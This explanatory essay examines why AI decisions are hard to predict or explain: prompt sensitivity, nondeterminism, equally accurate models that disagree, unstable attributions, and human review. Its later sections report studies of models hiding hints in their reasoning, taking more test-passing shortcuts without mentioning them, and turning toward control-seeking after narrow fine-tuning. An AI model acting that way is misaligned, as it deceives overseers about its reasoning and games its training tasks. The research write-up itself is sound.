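Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made an even smaller change in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. Tests of language models often begin with a few solved examples, and they varied only the character between these examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many school and university subjects, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o got 79 percent right with "@" and 33 percent with "?".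 Its average over all the characters was 69 percent, so the question mark was unusually harmful. Telling the model which character separated the examples improved accuracy, by about 14 points for Qwen.

Some of this sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. Scoring software that compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters, or searches its text for an exact phrase, may mark a correct answer wrong because it has an unexpected form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 wordings of each task. With the usual scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the 12 wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation was half a point.

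Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to wording than researchers had believed. This holds for average accuracy, but individual answers can change while the average stays the same. They had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, under all 12 wordings. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong, while for the rest, whether the model was right depended on the wording. On GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, correctness depended on the wording for 48 percent of questions. Two different wrong answers counted as agreement, so the model may have changed its answer more often than these figures suggest.

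These changes are hard to predict because the same wording can make a model stricter in one case and more lenient in another. Suppose a model approves Ann and refuses Ben under one wording, and does the opposite under another. Both wordings approve half of the applicants, and each applicant is approved half of the time, so the decision depends entirely on the combination of wording and applicant. In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) measured this effect in four models. Combinations of wording and example accounted for 54 percent of the variability in the results for individual examples, and for more than 70 percent on some tasks. Someone who knows that a wording usually helps therefore still can't tell whether it will help in the next case.

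Sadrieh also found a way to reduce the problem during training. When a model learns from several wordings of one task, each wording produces its own adjustments to the model's numbers. For 57 percent of those numbers, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions, which standard training averages. Keeping only the adjustments in the majority direction nearly halved the variability for individual examples in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy.

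Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2024. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on tasks such as rebooking a flight or finding information on the web. Most coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but many did worse when the researchers paraphrased the instructions. The newest models generally showed modest improvements. The researchers compared overall success rates, so their measure also misses cases where one task starts to fail and another starts to succeed.

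*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that 28 of 34 models did worse on MMLU when the questions were paraphrased, but the order of the models stayed largely the same. That stability helps someone choosing between two models, but not someone trying to predict how one of them will answer a particular question.

### The same prompt twice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to these probabilities. Users can turn this randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt often produces different text when it is run again.

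*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, investigates why a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. In it, Horace He describes sending a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words about Feynman's birth in 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

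The initial cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

A user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server processes requests together in batches, and the software divides up its sums differently for large and small batches, which changes the rounding. Many engineers had blamed the variation on the chips, which do thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in a varying order. But Horace He found that a chip gave exactly the same result every time it repeated the same multiplication.

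These differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Such a near-tie is another example of a decision boundary, and a long text gives the model hundreds of chances to come close to one. Once one token differs, the model chooses every later token based on a different preceding text.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely available program for running language models, adopted the method.

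For agents, a small difference early on can mean a different outcome. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and calculated the consistency of each task as

$$(2p-1)^2$$

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and small models often matched or beat large ones. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so for them some of the variation may be deliberate randomness.

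An auditor who reruns a refused application to check the lender's explanation may get an approval, even though neither the model nor the application has changed. To reproduce the refusal, the auditor would need the batch size as well as the model's file, unless the lender uses software that gives the same result at any batch size.

### One deleted record

Changes to the training data can reverse a decision even when the model is as simple as possible. Suppose a lender has four past cases. It refused applicants with incomes of 20 and 30 thousand euros and approved applicants with 50 and 60 thousand. Its training method puts the threshold halfway between the highest refused income and the lowest approved one:

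$$\frac{30+50}{2}=40$$

A new applicant earns 38 thousand, so the lender refuses her. If the lender deletes the record of the customer who earns 30 thousand, perhaps at that customer's request, the highest refused income becomes 20 thousand, the threshold falls to 35 thousand, and the same applicant gets the loan.

| Deleted record | New threshold | Applicant at 38 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Refused |
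| 20 | 40 | Refused |
| 30 | 35 | Approved |
| 50 | 45 | Refused |
| 60 | 40 | Refused |

The rule is transparent throughout. "You were refused because your income is below 40" is a faithful and complete explanation, and anyone who reads it can predict every decision the current model will make. But it leaves out the other person whose record put the threshold at 40, and it can't be used to predict what the lender will decide after retraining the model.

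Changes in training data matter most to an applicant who acts on an explanation. Suppose a lender refuses her a loan, and she raises her income from 38 to 41 thousand to meet the threshold she was given. Meanwhile, someone who earns 45 thousand fails to repay a loan, so the lender adds the case to its records as one it should have refused. When the lender retrains the model, the threshold rises to 47.5 thousand and it refuses her again, even though the first explanation was correct when she received it.

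### Equally accurate models that disagree

Using the midpoint as the threshold is only a convention. Any threshold above 30 and up to 50 fits the lender's four records perfectly, so they don't determine whether to approve the applicant at 38. She would be approved with a threshold of 37 but refused with one of 39. This is a simple case of predictive multiplicity, in which several models are about equally accurate overall but decide individual cases differently.

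Statisticians have known of the problem for decades. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces it to a 1989 book by McCullagh and Nelder and to Leo Breiman's writing in 2001. Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The narrower term "predictive multiplicity" comes from Marx and colleagues, who defined it in 2020 as disagreement between models within the same range of accuracy, according to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025).

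Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a measure for individuals. First, collect all the models whose accuracy is close enough to that of the best one. This collection is the Rashomon set R. Then count how many of them would approve the person, n₁, and how many would refuse, n₀. The conflict ratio is the share of models in the minority:

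$$c(x)=\frac{\min\{n_1(x),\,n_0(x)\}}{|R|}$$

If the lender's possible thresholds are spread evenly between 30 and 50, the applicant at 38 is approved under 40 percent of them, so her conflict ratio is 0.4. The ratio is 0.25 for an applicant at 45 and zero for anyone below 30 or above 50.

Frohnapfel and colleagues calculated how many people in COMPAS, a data set about American defendants and whether they reoffended, receive conflicting predictions from different models. An existing algorithm can list the whole Rashomon set for small decision trees, and in this case the set contained more than two million trees. About 52 percent of the people received at least one prediction that conflicted with the others. With only 500 trees, trained in the ordinary way, the researchers still found conflicts for 48 percent.

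These figures include a person even if only one of two million trees disagrees, so they don't mean that half of the predictions were close to a coin toss. They also depend on how much accuracy a model may lose and still count as comparable. In other experiments in the same paper, the limit was ten percentage points, which many lenders would consider a large loss.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of four image classifiers on each of five kinds of medical image. The copies within a group differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The share of images on which at least one copy disagreed ranged from 1.2 percent, for one classifier of blood cells, to 50 percent, for one classifier of breast ultrasound scans, where a patient's label could depend on those starting values.

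Almost all the copies within a group were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. For breast ultrasound, this is partly because there were only 156 test images, too few to detect even fairly large differences. With more images, the researchers might have ruled out some of the copies. But a hospital with a small test set has the same difficulty telling copies apart, and still has to choose one.

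More accurate models disagree less often, because two models that give different labels can't both be right. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two independently trained copies of a model disagree about as often as each one is wrong, if their stated probabilities are reliable on average. Two such copies with 95 percent accuracy should therefore disagree on about 5 percent of cases. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* cites research showing that disagreements cluster near decision boundaries and disproportionately affect people from minority groups.

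Someone who can run the hospital's chosen copy can still predict its labels. Knowing only the training data, the type of model and its accuracy is not always enough to predict them, because many models fit that description and make different decisions.

### When retraining changes the reasons

Retraining can also change the explanation for a decision even when the decision stays the same. If income and debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated, a model can get much of the same information from either, and chance may determine which it relies on more.

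Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that in such cases no ranking of features by importance can have three desirable properties at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce. It is complete if it decides every pair, without ties. (This is not the completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

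The proof assumes that training can produce one model in which income has the larger attribution and another in which debt does. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put debt first, which is a contradiction. Putting debt first leads to the same contradiction with the first model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

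The argument depends on the assumption that both models can occur. This is easy to justify if the two features are interchangeable in the data, because swapping their roles in any model produces an equally accurate model with the attributions reversed. Correlation alone is not enough. In data on 32,581 loans from the American company Lending Club, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and consistently ranked higher. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs of features in that dataset.

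To find out how common the problem is, they surveyed 77 public datasets. For each, they trained 20 models made of many decision trees, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated features, more than 10 percent of the models ranked the two in the less common order. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable. The rate was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for the rest. Since one pair is enough, and datasets with many features have many pairs, most of the ranking may still be reliable in an unstable dataset.

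Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model retrained 20 times. SHAP might rank income as the main factor in about half of the retrainings and the debt ratio in the other half, so a refused applicant's official reason would depend on the random seed. The instability they measured on credit data varied widely. In one artificial dataset, income and the debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but swapped ranks in only 8 percent of comparisons. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five closely related kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, the main reason for refusal differed between models for 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants.

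Lenders in the United States have to state their principal reasons accurately. The conflicting notices could each meet that duty, because each could be faithful to the model that produced it. But an applicant who learns that her bonus was the main reason can't assume it will still be after the model is retrained.

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train several models and average their attributions. Suppose one model gives income 0.5 and debt 0.3, and another gives income 0.3 and debt 0.5. The averages are both 0.4, so the features tie. This gives up completeness, but the order it omits was only a product of chance. If one feature really is more important, the average will reveal it, given enough models. To keep the risk of a wrong order at or below 5 percent, the number of models M must be at least

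$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the true gap between the two features' average attributions and σ is the standard deviation of the gap from one model to the next. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For one pair of measurements in a breast cancer dataset, Δ was only 0.15 times σ, which requires about 120. In tests on artificial data, averaging over 25 models cut the rate at which correlated features changed places from between 16 and 19 percent to between 3 and 4 percent.

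Averaging explanations across models can mislead a refused applicant about the decision. In the method of Caraker and colleagues, a single model still makes the decisions, and only the explanation comes from the average. If the lender uses the first model above, income counted for more in the decision, so reporting a tie is unfaithful to that model. The lender can avoid this by basing its decisions on the average score of all the models. Because a Shapley share is an average of differences between outputs, the shares for the average score are exactly the average of the models' shares. The explanation is then steadier and faithful to the system that made the decision.

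### Small fine-tuning sets with wide effects

Deleting a record from the lender's data moved one threshold and affected only applicants near it. But training a language model on a little extra data can change its behaviour in areas that the data doesn't cover. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means they continue training it on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on even a small amount of harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

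Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can produce harmful behaviour across many unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the type of harm depends on the type of training data. Models trained to write insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations. Someone who read the insecure code before training would have had little reason to expect it to affect answers on other subjects. Researchers still disagree about why this happens.

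The effect is also uneven, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes how a model may answer some questions harmfully and others normally after the same fine-tuning. There is some evidence that this pattern is predictable with access to the model's internals. The model's activations as it read a question before the narrow training helped to predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards.

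Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that emergent misalignment is as robust as earlier reports suggested. They reproduced it, but found that it was highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had also reported that a little good data could quickly reverse the damage, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers in the data. These results weaken the case that narrow data generally tends to corrupt a model. They do little to help anyone predict the result of a particular fine-tuning run, because a developer is unlikely to think of checking the length of the answers.

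### Cases that stay the same

Many decisions are far from any boundary. In the example with four records, deleting any one record leaves the threshold between 35 and 45 thousand, so it doesn't affect anyone who earns less than 35 thousand or more than 45 thousand. All of the more than two million trees made the same prediction for nearly half of the people in the COMPAS data. For one type of blood cell classifier, all 50 copies agreed on 98.8 percent of the images. An observer can predict these decisions without knowing which model is in use.

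Comparing copies of a classifier can also show which cases are unsafe to predict. Lockfisch and colleagues combined two, five or ten copies, accepted a label only if all of them agreed, and left the other cases to a doctor. Two such groups usually agreed with each other more often than two single models did, and their labels were more often correct. There were exceptions among the breast ultrasound classifiers. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a label is correct, because all the copies made some of the same mistakes on the chest X-rays. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend a similar approach under the AI Act, in which people review the cases where comparable models conflict.

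A lender can stop retraining from changing its decisions by freezing its model. The income threshold then stays at 40 thousand, and an applicant who raises her income from 38 to 41 thousand will get the loan. Freezing does not make a language model less sensitive to wording, and repeat runs can still differ unless the software always adds numbers in the same order. A lender also can't keep a model frozen forever, because incomes and prices change and the old threshold gradually becomes a worse guide to who will repay. But it could keep the old model for a stated period and honour its decisions for anyone who acted on an explanation from it.

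## Reviewing a decision step by step

If a lender keeps its old model on file, an auditor could also, in principle, go through a past decision one calculation at a time. For the lender with an income threshold, this means comparing the applicant's income with the threshold. A large language model does so many calculations that nobody could get through the ones that produce its first word.

### How long it would take

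To produce a token, a computer multiplies each parameter it uses by another number and adds the result to a running total. That makes about two operations per parameter. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token therefore performs about 200 billion operations for each token. At one operation per second, day and night, a person would need

$$\frac{2\times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds}}{3.16\times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year}}\approx 6{,}300\ \text{years}$$

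An answer of 300 tokens would take one person 1.9 million years. A million people who divided the work perfectly would need about two days per token and just under two years for the whole answer.

A person who reviewed a decision step by step would learn very little from it. A typical step might be to multiply 0.013 by −2.4 and add the result to a total, and that step has no recognisable connection with income or debt. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on the same difficulty. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and it would be hard to find the water's temperature or turbulence in it.

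### Opaque processes and unsurveyable proofs

Humphreys, a philosopher of science, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. A lender's secret income threshold is opaque to applicants only until the lender publishes it. A calculation with 200 billion steps per token is essentially opaque to everyone, if all those steps are relevant.

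An auditor might not need to see a model's individual multiplications if a coarser description contained everything that mattered to the decision. Similarly, Humphreys points out that one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another considers too trivial to mention. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, so a partial record can still be an improvement.

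Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, but according to Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), he saw the connection with neural networks about thirty years ago. Physicists already relied on simulations they could not follow in practice, so neural networks could still be a useful source of knowledge even if people could not follow them either.

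Mathematicians had a similar debate about proofs. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof required a computer to check more than 1,800 cases, too many for anyone to check by hand, and some mathematicians did not accept it. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through and verify it. Humphreys thinks it unfortunate that this debate concentrated on whether such an argument is still a proof in the usual sense. A person who has to rely on the result has the more practical problem of how to justify confidence in an argument that no one can follow.

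### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Somebody builds a software system for a purpose and decides that it is good enough to use. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that a reviewer can examine that decision without following the system's calculations, and that people who call software inscrutable are looking at the wrong level.

Kroll describes two ways of doing this. Intensional understanding comes from the system's design, including what it is for, how its designers meant to achieve that and which alternatives they rejected. For example, aircraft engineers might start from the requirement that a pilot's control always moves the right part of the wing, then install several motors so that it still does if one fails. Extensional understanding comes from real inputs and outputs. The news organisation ProPublica used this method on COMPAS, an American tool for predicting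 reoffending, and found that it wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

Kroll also gives the example of a credit model, which might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and are more likely to repay. The correlation could be strong, but clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could dress up. A reviewer who asks what the model is supposed to measure will reject the model without needing to know how it weighs each item of clothing.

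This kind of review explains less about individual decisions. *Transparency as design publicity* proposes a similar approach, in which the owner of a system publishes its goal, how the code pursues that goal and how well it performs. In one of its examples, a stadium uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. A fan wrongly stopped at the gate could learn from these documents why the stadium bought the system and perhaps how often it makes mistakes, but not why it mistook her face for someone else's. Kroll accepts this limitation. He doesn't think an individual right to explanation remedies opacity, and would prefer operators to publish their assumptions and their reasons for considering the system adequate.

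The argument is convincing for a credit score, which has one purpose and a measurable outcome. It is weaker for a general language model, because people use it for tasks its developers never listed, and they didn't write the rules it follows. Kroll answers that deploying an inadequate system is malpractice. That may settle who is to blame, but a reviewer still won't know how the system reached a particular answer. Kroll also concedes that audits are not guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanism.

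His claim that reproducibility is a design choice is better supported. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab have since shown that it can be a design choice for language models too, by getting one to give 1,000 identical answers.

### Written reasoning as the record

Reviewers who want to know how a language model reached a particular answer mostly read its written reasoning. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that this text can be part of the process that produced the answer, which is impossible for an explanation written afterwards. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to produce the next token, a limit researchers call its depth. To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step. The text is also short enough to review, since a thousand words take about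 four minutes to read.

This record can mislead a reviewer by being false or incomplete. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt that tells models not to write anything that doesn't represent their true reasoning, and not to leave out anything causally important. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. If it cites her income, which made no difference, the record is false. If it describes her debts correctly but leaves out the postcode, the record is incomplete. The omission is harder to catch because every sentence is accurate.

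Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so they change something and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, it probably didn't need that half. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites this work as evidence that reasoning may be unfaithful, especially in larger models. It also cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that reasoning can be "performative", meaning that a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

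Other experiments change the question. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the study checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Some hints included a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned those hints 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent, so a reviewer relying on the reasoning would usually have missed this crucial information.

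Anthropic also trained models on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded the models for choosing those answers. The models learned to choose them more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time.

The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that models given a hint often invent a derivation that leads to the suggested answer instead of mentioning the hint. It also describes silent error corrections, in which a model makes a mistake in its written reasoning, corrects it internally without changing the text, and gives the right answer. A reviewer who checks this reasoning line by line will find a real error and may reject a correct decision because of it.

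*Lie to Me* cites an experiment in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without that training, though it used only one set of questions and only hints about what the user believed. More generally, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* points out that most of these methods judge a whole response or a whole model. Someone reviewing a decision step by step needs to know which steps actually mattered.

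### A training run that hid the shortcuts

Training can make written reasoning less informative even if nobody intends it to. Google's October 2026 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The run was small and not part of any production model.

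Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the model takes 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number of shortcuts grows by 26 percent, just as the number of signs of them did.

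| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model would be taking a quarter more shortcuts overall, and four times as many that its output doesn't mention. A reviewer who counts only the mentioned shortcuts would still report an improvement of about a tenth.

This was a single small run, but Google could compare it with a similar one in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. At the end of the penalised run, the model still mentioned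 almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so the record was worse but still had some value.

### When a model has to write its steps down

The hints in Anthropic's experiments were easy to use, since a model that reads "the answer is C" can choose C without working anything out. If the hint were a long calculation whose result gave the letter, the model would probably have to write the calculation down, where a reviewer would see it. Work from 2025 by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx supports this. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarises their work as finding that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to do the task.

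Monitoring a model's written reasoning can help people catch it carrying out a complicated plan. Hashim reports that OpenAI has already caught misaligned behaviour this way during training. Monitoring is less useful for ordinary decisions. A model doesn't need to work through any steps to refuse a loan because of a postcode, so it could do so without mentioning postcodes in its reasoning.

The range of tasks that a model can do without writing may also grow. In September 2026, the technology news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation before each token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny it but replied that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023 that could do little in one step. If so, Hashim reasons, Astra must still write down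 much of its reasoning. Pachocki also said that OpenAI is committed to keeping written reasoning interpretable, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

### Whether reviewers notice errors

Even a faithful record helps only if its readers notice what is wrong. Kroll warns of automation bias, the tendency to believe an answer more readily because it came from a machine. Explanations can make this worse, because the system also explains its wrong outputs, and when a wrong output looks plausible, its explanation may too.

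Psychologists studied automation bias long before language models existed. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who monitored instruments in a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events it did not point out, and some followed its recommendations even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

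Experts are also susceptible. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, but the researchers had deliberately made some of these ratings wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
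|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These radiologists could see the mammogram and could have judged it independently. A reviewer who has only a model's written reasoning is in a weaker position, because the model produced both the decision and the evidence for it.

Experience clearly helped, and people in other jobs may defer less. But these results are a reason not to assume that a human check works just because a law requires one. The AI Act requires two people to separately confirm some biometric identifications. This protects against one person's carelessness, but less well against an error that the system's output makes both of them more likely to make. Kroll recommends measuring whether explanations help the person and the machine perform a specific task better together. An organisation could do this by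 slipping known errors into its reviewers' work and counting how many they find.

### Letting a computer check the result

For some decisions, nobody needs to follow the steps because a computer can check the result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that AI agents had proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started.

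In the process, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading all of that would take about 740 years. Mathematicians can still be sure the proof is correct, because OpenAI had another model, GPT-6 Astra, translate it into Lean and verify it, which took another 17 hours.

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which every statement and every inference has an exact form. A small program called the kernel accepts each step of a proof only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. This check does not depend on how the agents found the proof. Scientific American writes that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" correctness, and Quanta Magazine reports that the check gives mathematicians confidence in the result. People still have to confirm that the theorem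 in Lean matches the prize problem, but they need to read only the statement and its definitions to do this.

The four colour theorem had a similar history. Georges Gonthier led a project that rewrote its proof for another proof checker, Rocq (then called Coq). The proof is still too long for a person to check, but anyone who doubts it can now inspect the checker's kernel, which is much smaller than the proof and is the same for every theorem.

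Checking a result in this way doesn't make the search predictable. OpenAI did not know in advance whether flows always stay smooth, so it asked some groups of agents to prove that they do and others to prove that they don't. Its researchers were surprised when the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The Lean proof also doesn't record why the agents pursued one idea and dropped another.

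This kind of check requires an exact standard of correctness, set independently of the system, and a result that a computer can compare with that standard. Few everyday decisions fully meet both conditions, but many have a part that does.

| Decision | What a computer can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Every step follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement matches the original question |
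| A chess move that forces checkmate | Every possible reply loses | Nothing about whether the move wins |
| A delivery route | The van makes every stop on time | Often, whether a shorter route exists |
| A ranking of patients for kidneys | The order follows the hospital's rule | Whether the rule is fair |
| A loan refusal | The lender's model gives this output for these figures | Whether the applicant would have repaid |

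Even an exact standard may not be enough to check a decision. To show that a delivery route is the shortest, a computer may have to rule out an enormous number of alternatives, as with the best move in chess.

In the last two cases, the difficulty is the standard itself. Even if a solver proves that high debt guarantees a refusal, the refusal may still be wrong. A lender can eventually check its approvals by seeing which borrowers repay, but it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

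## Experiments in which people predict a model's decisions

To test whether an explanation helps people predict a model, researchers ask people what the model will do, run it and count how often the predictions were right. This is easier than checking whether a loan refusal was right.

A forward simulation experiment usually has a training phase and a test phase. In training, participants see inputs with the model's decisions and, in some groups, explanations. In the test, they predict the model's decisions on new inputs. The explanations must not reveal the test answers. LIME's display, for example, can include the probability the model gives to each answer, so participants who see it during the test can read off the decision. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) criticises three earlier experiments for testing people on the same cases they had seen explained.

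The experiment also needs a comparison without explanations, because people can learn a lot from decisions alone. Someone who has watched a lender approve ten high earners and refuse ten low earners can guess the next decision.

Participants may predict the right answer instead of the model's answer. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 film reviews correctly. A participant who ignores the model and judges the reviews well will predict about 90 of its decisions. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. A participant who always gives the true answer then scores only 50 percent. But such a test contains far more mistakes than the model makes in practice, so the scores don't show how well people would predict its decisions in everyday use.

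Another solution is to make outside knowledge useless. In a pilot for a study of house prices, *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023), participants relied on their existing beliefs about things like crime rates, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models standing in for human participants also tend to solve the task themselves.

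### Which methods helped

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the decisions of two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal data to estimate whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the decisions on new cases, studied the same examples with explanations, and then predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the decision on an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of the decision on the original input.

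The explanations came from five methods: LIME, anchors, a series of edits leading to the opposite decision, a comparison with the most similar typical case (a prototype), and a combination of these. Without explanations, students correctly predicted 63 percent of the decisions on reviews and 71 percent of those on incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. Prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 1 to 18 points. The other methods brought no clear improvement, and the combination raised accuracy on incomes by only a third of a point.

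Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, testing the five methods by type of data and, separately, by type of test. Two were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME's success on the income data is still plausible, because Bilodeau and colleagues found that LIME predicted the effects of small changes on some tables, though not on images. The experiment was too small to rule out moderate benefits from the other methods.

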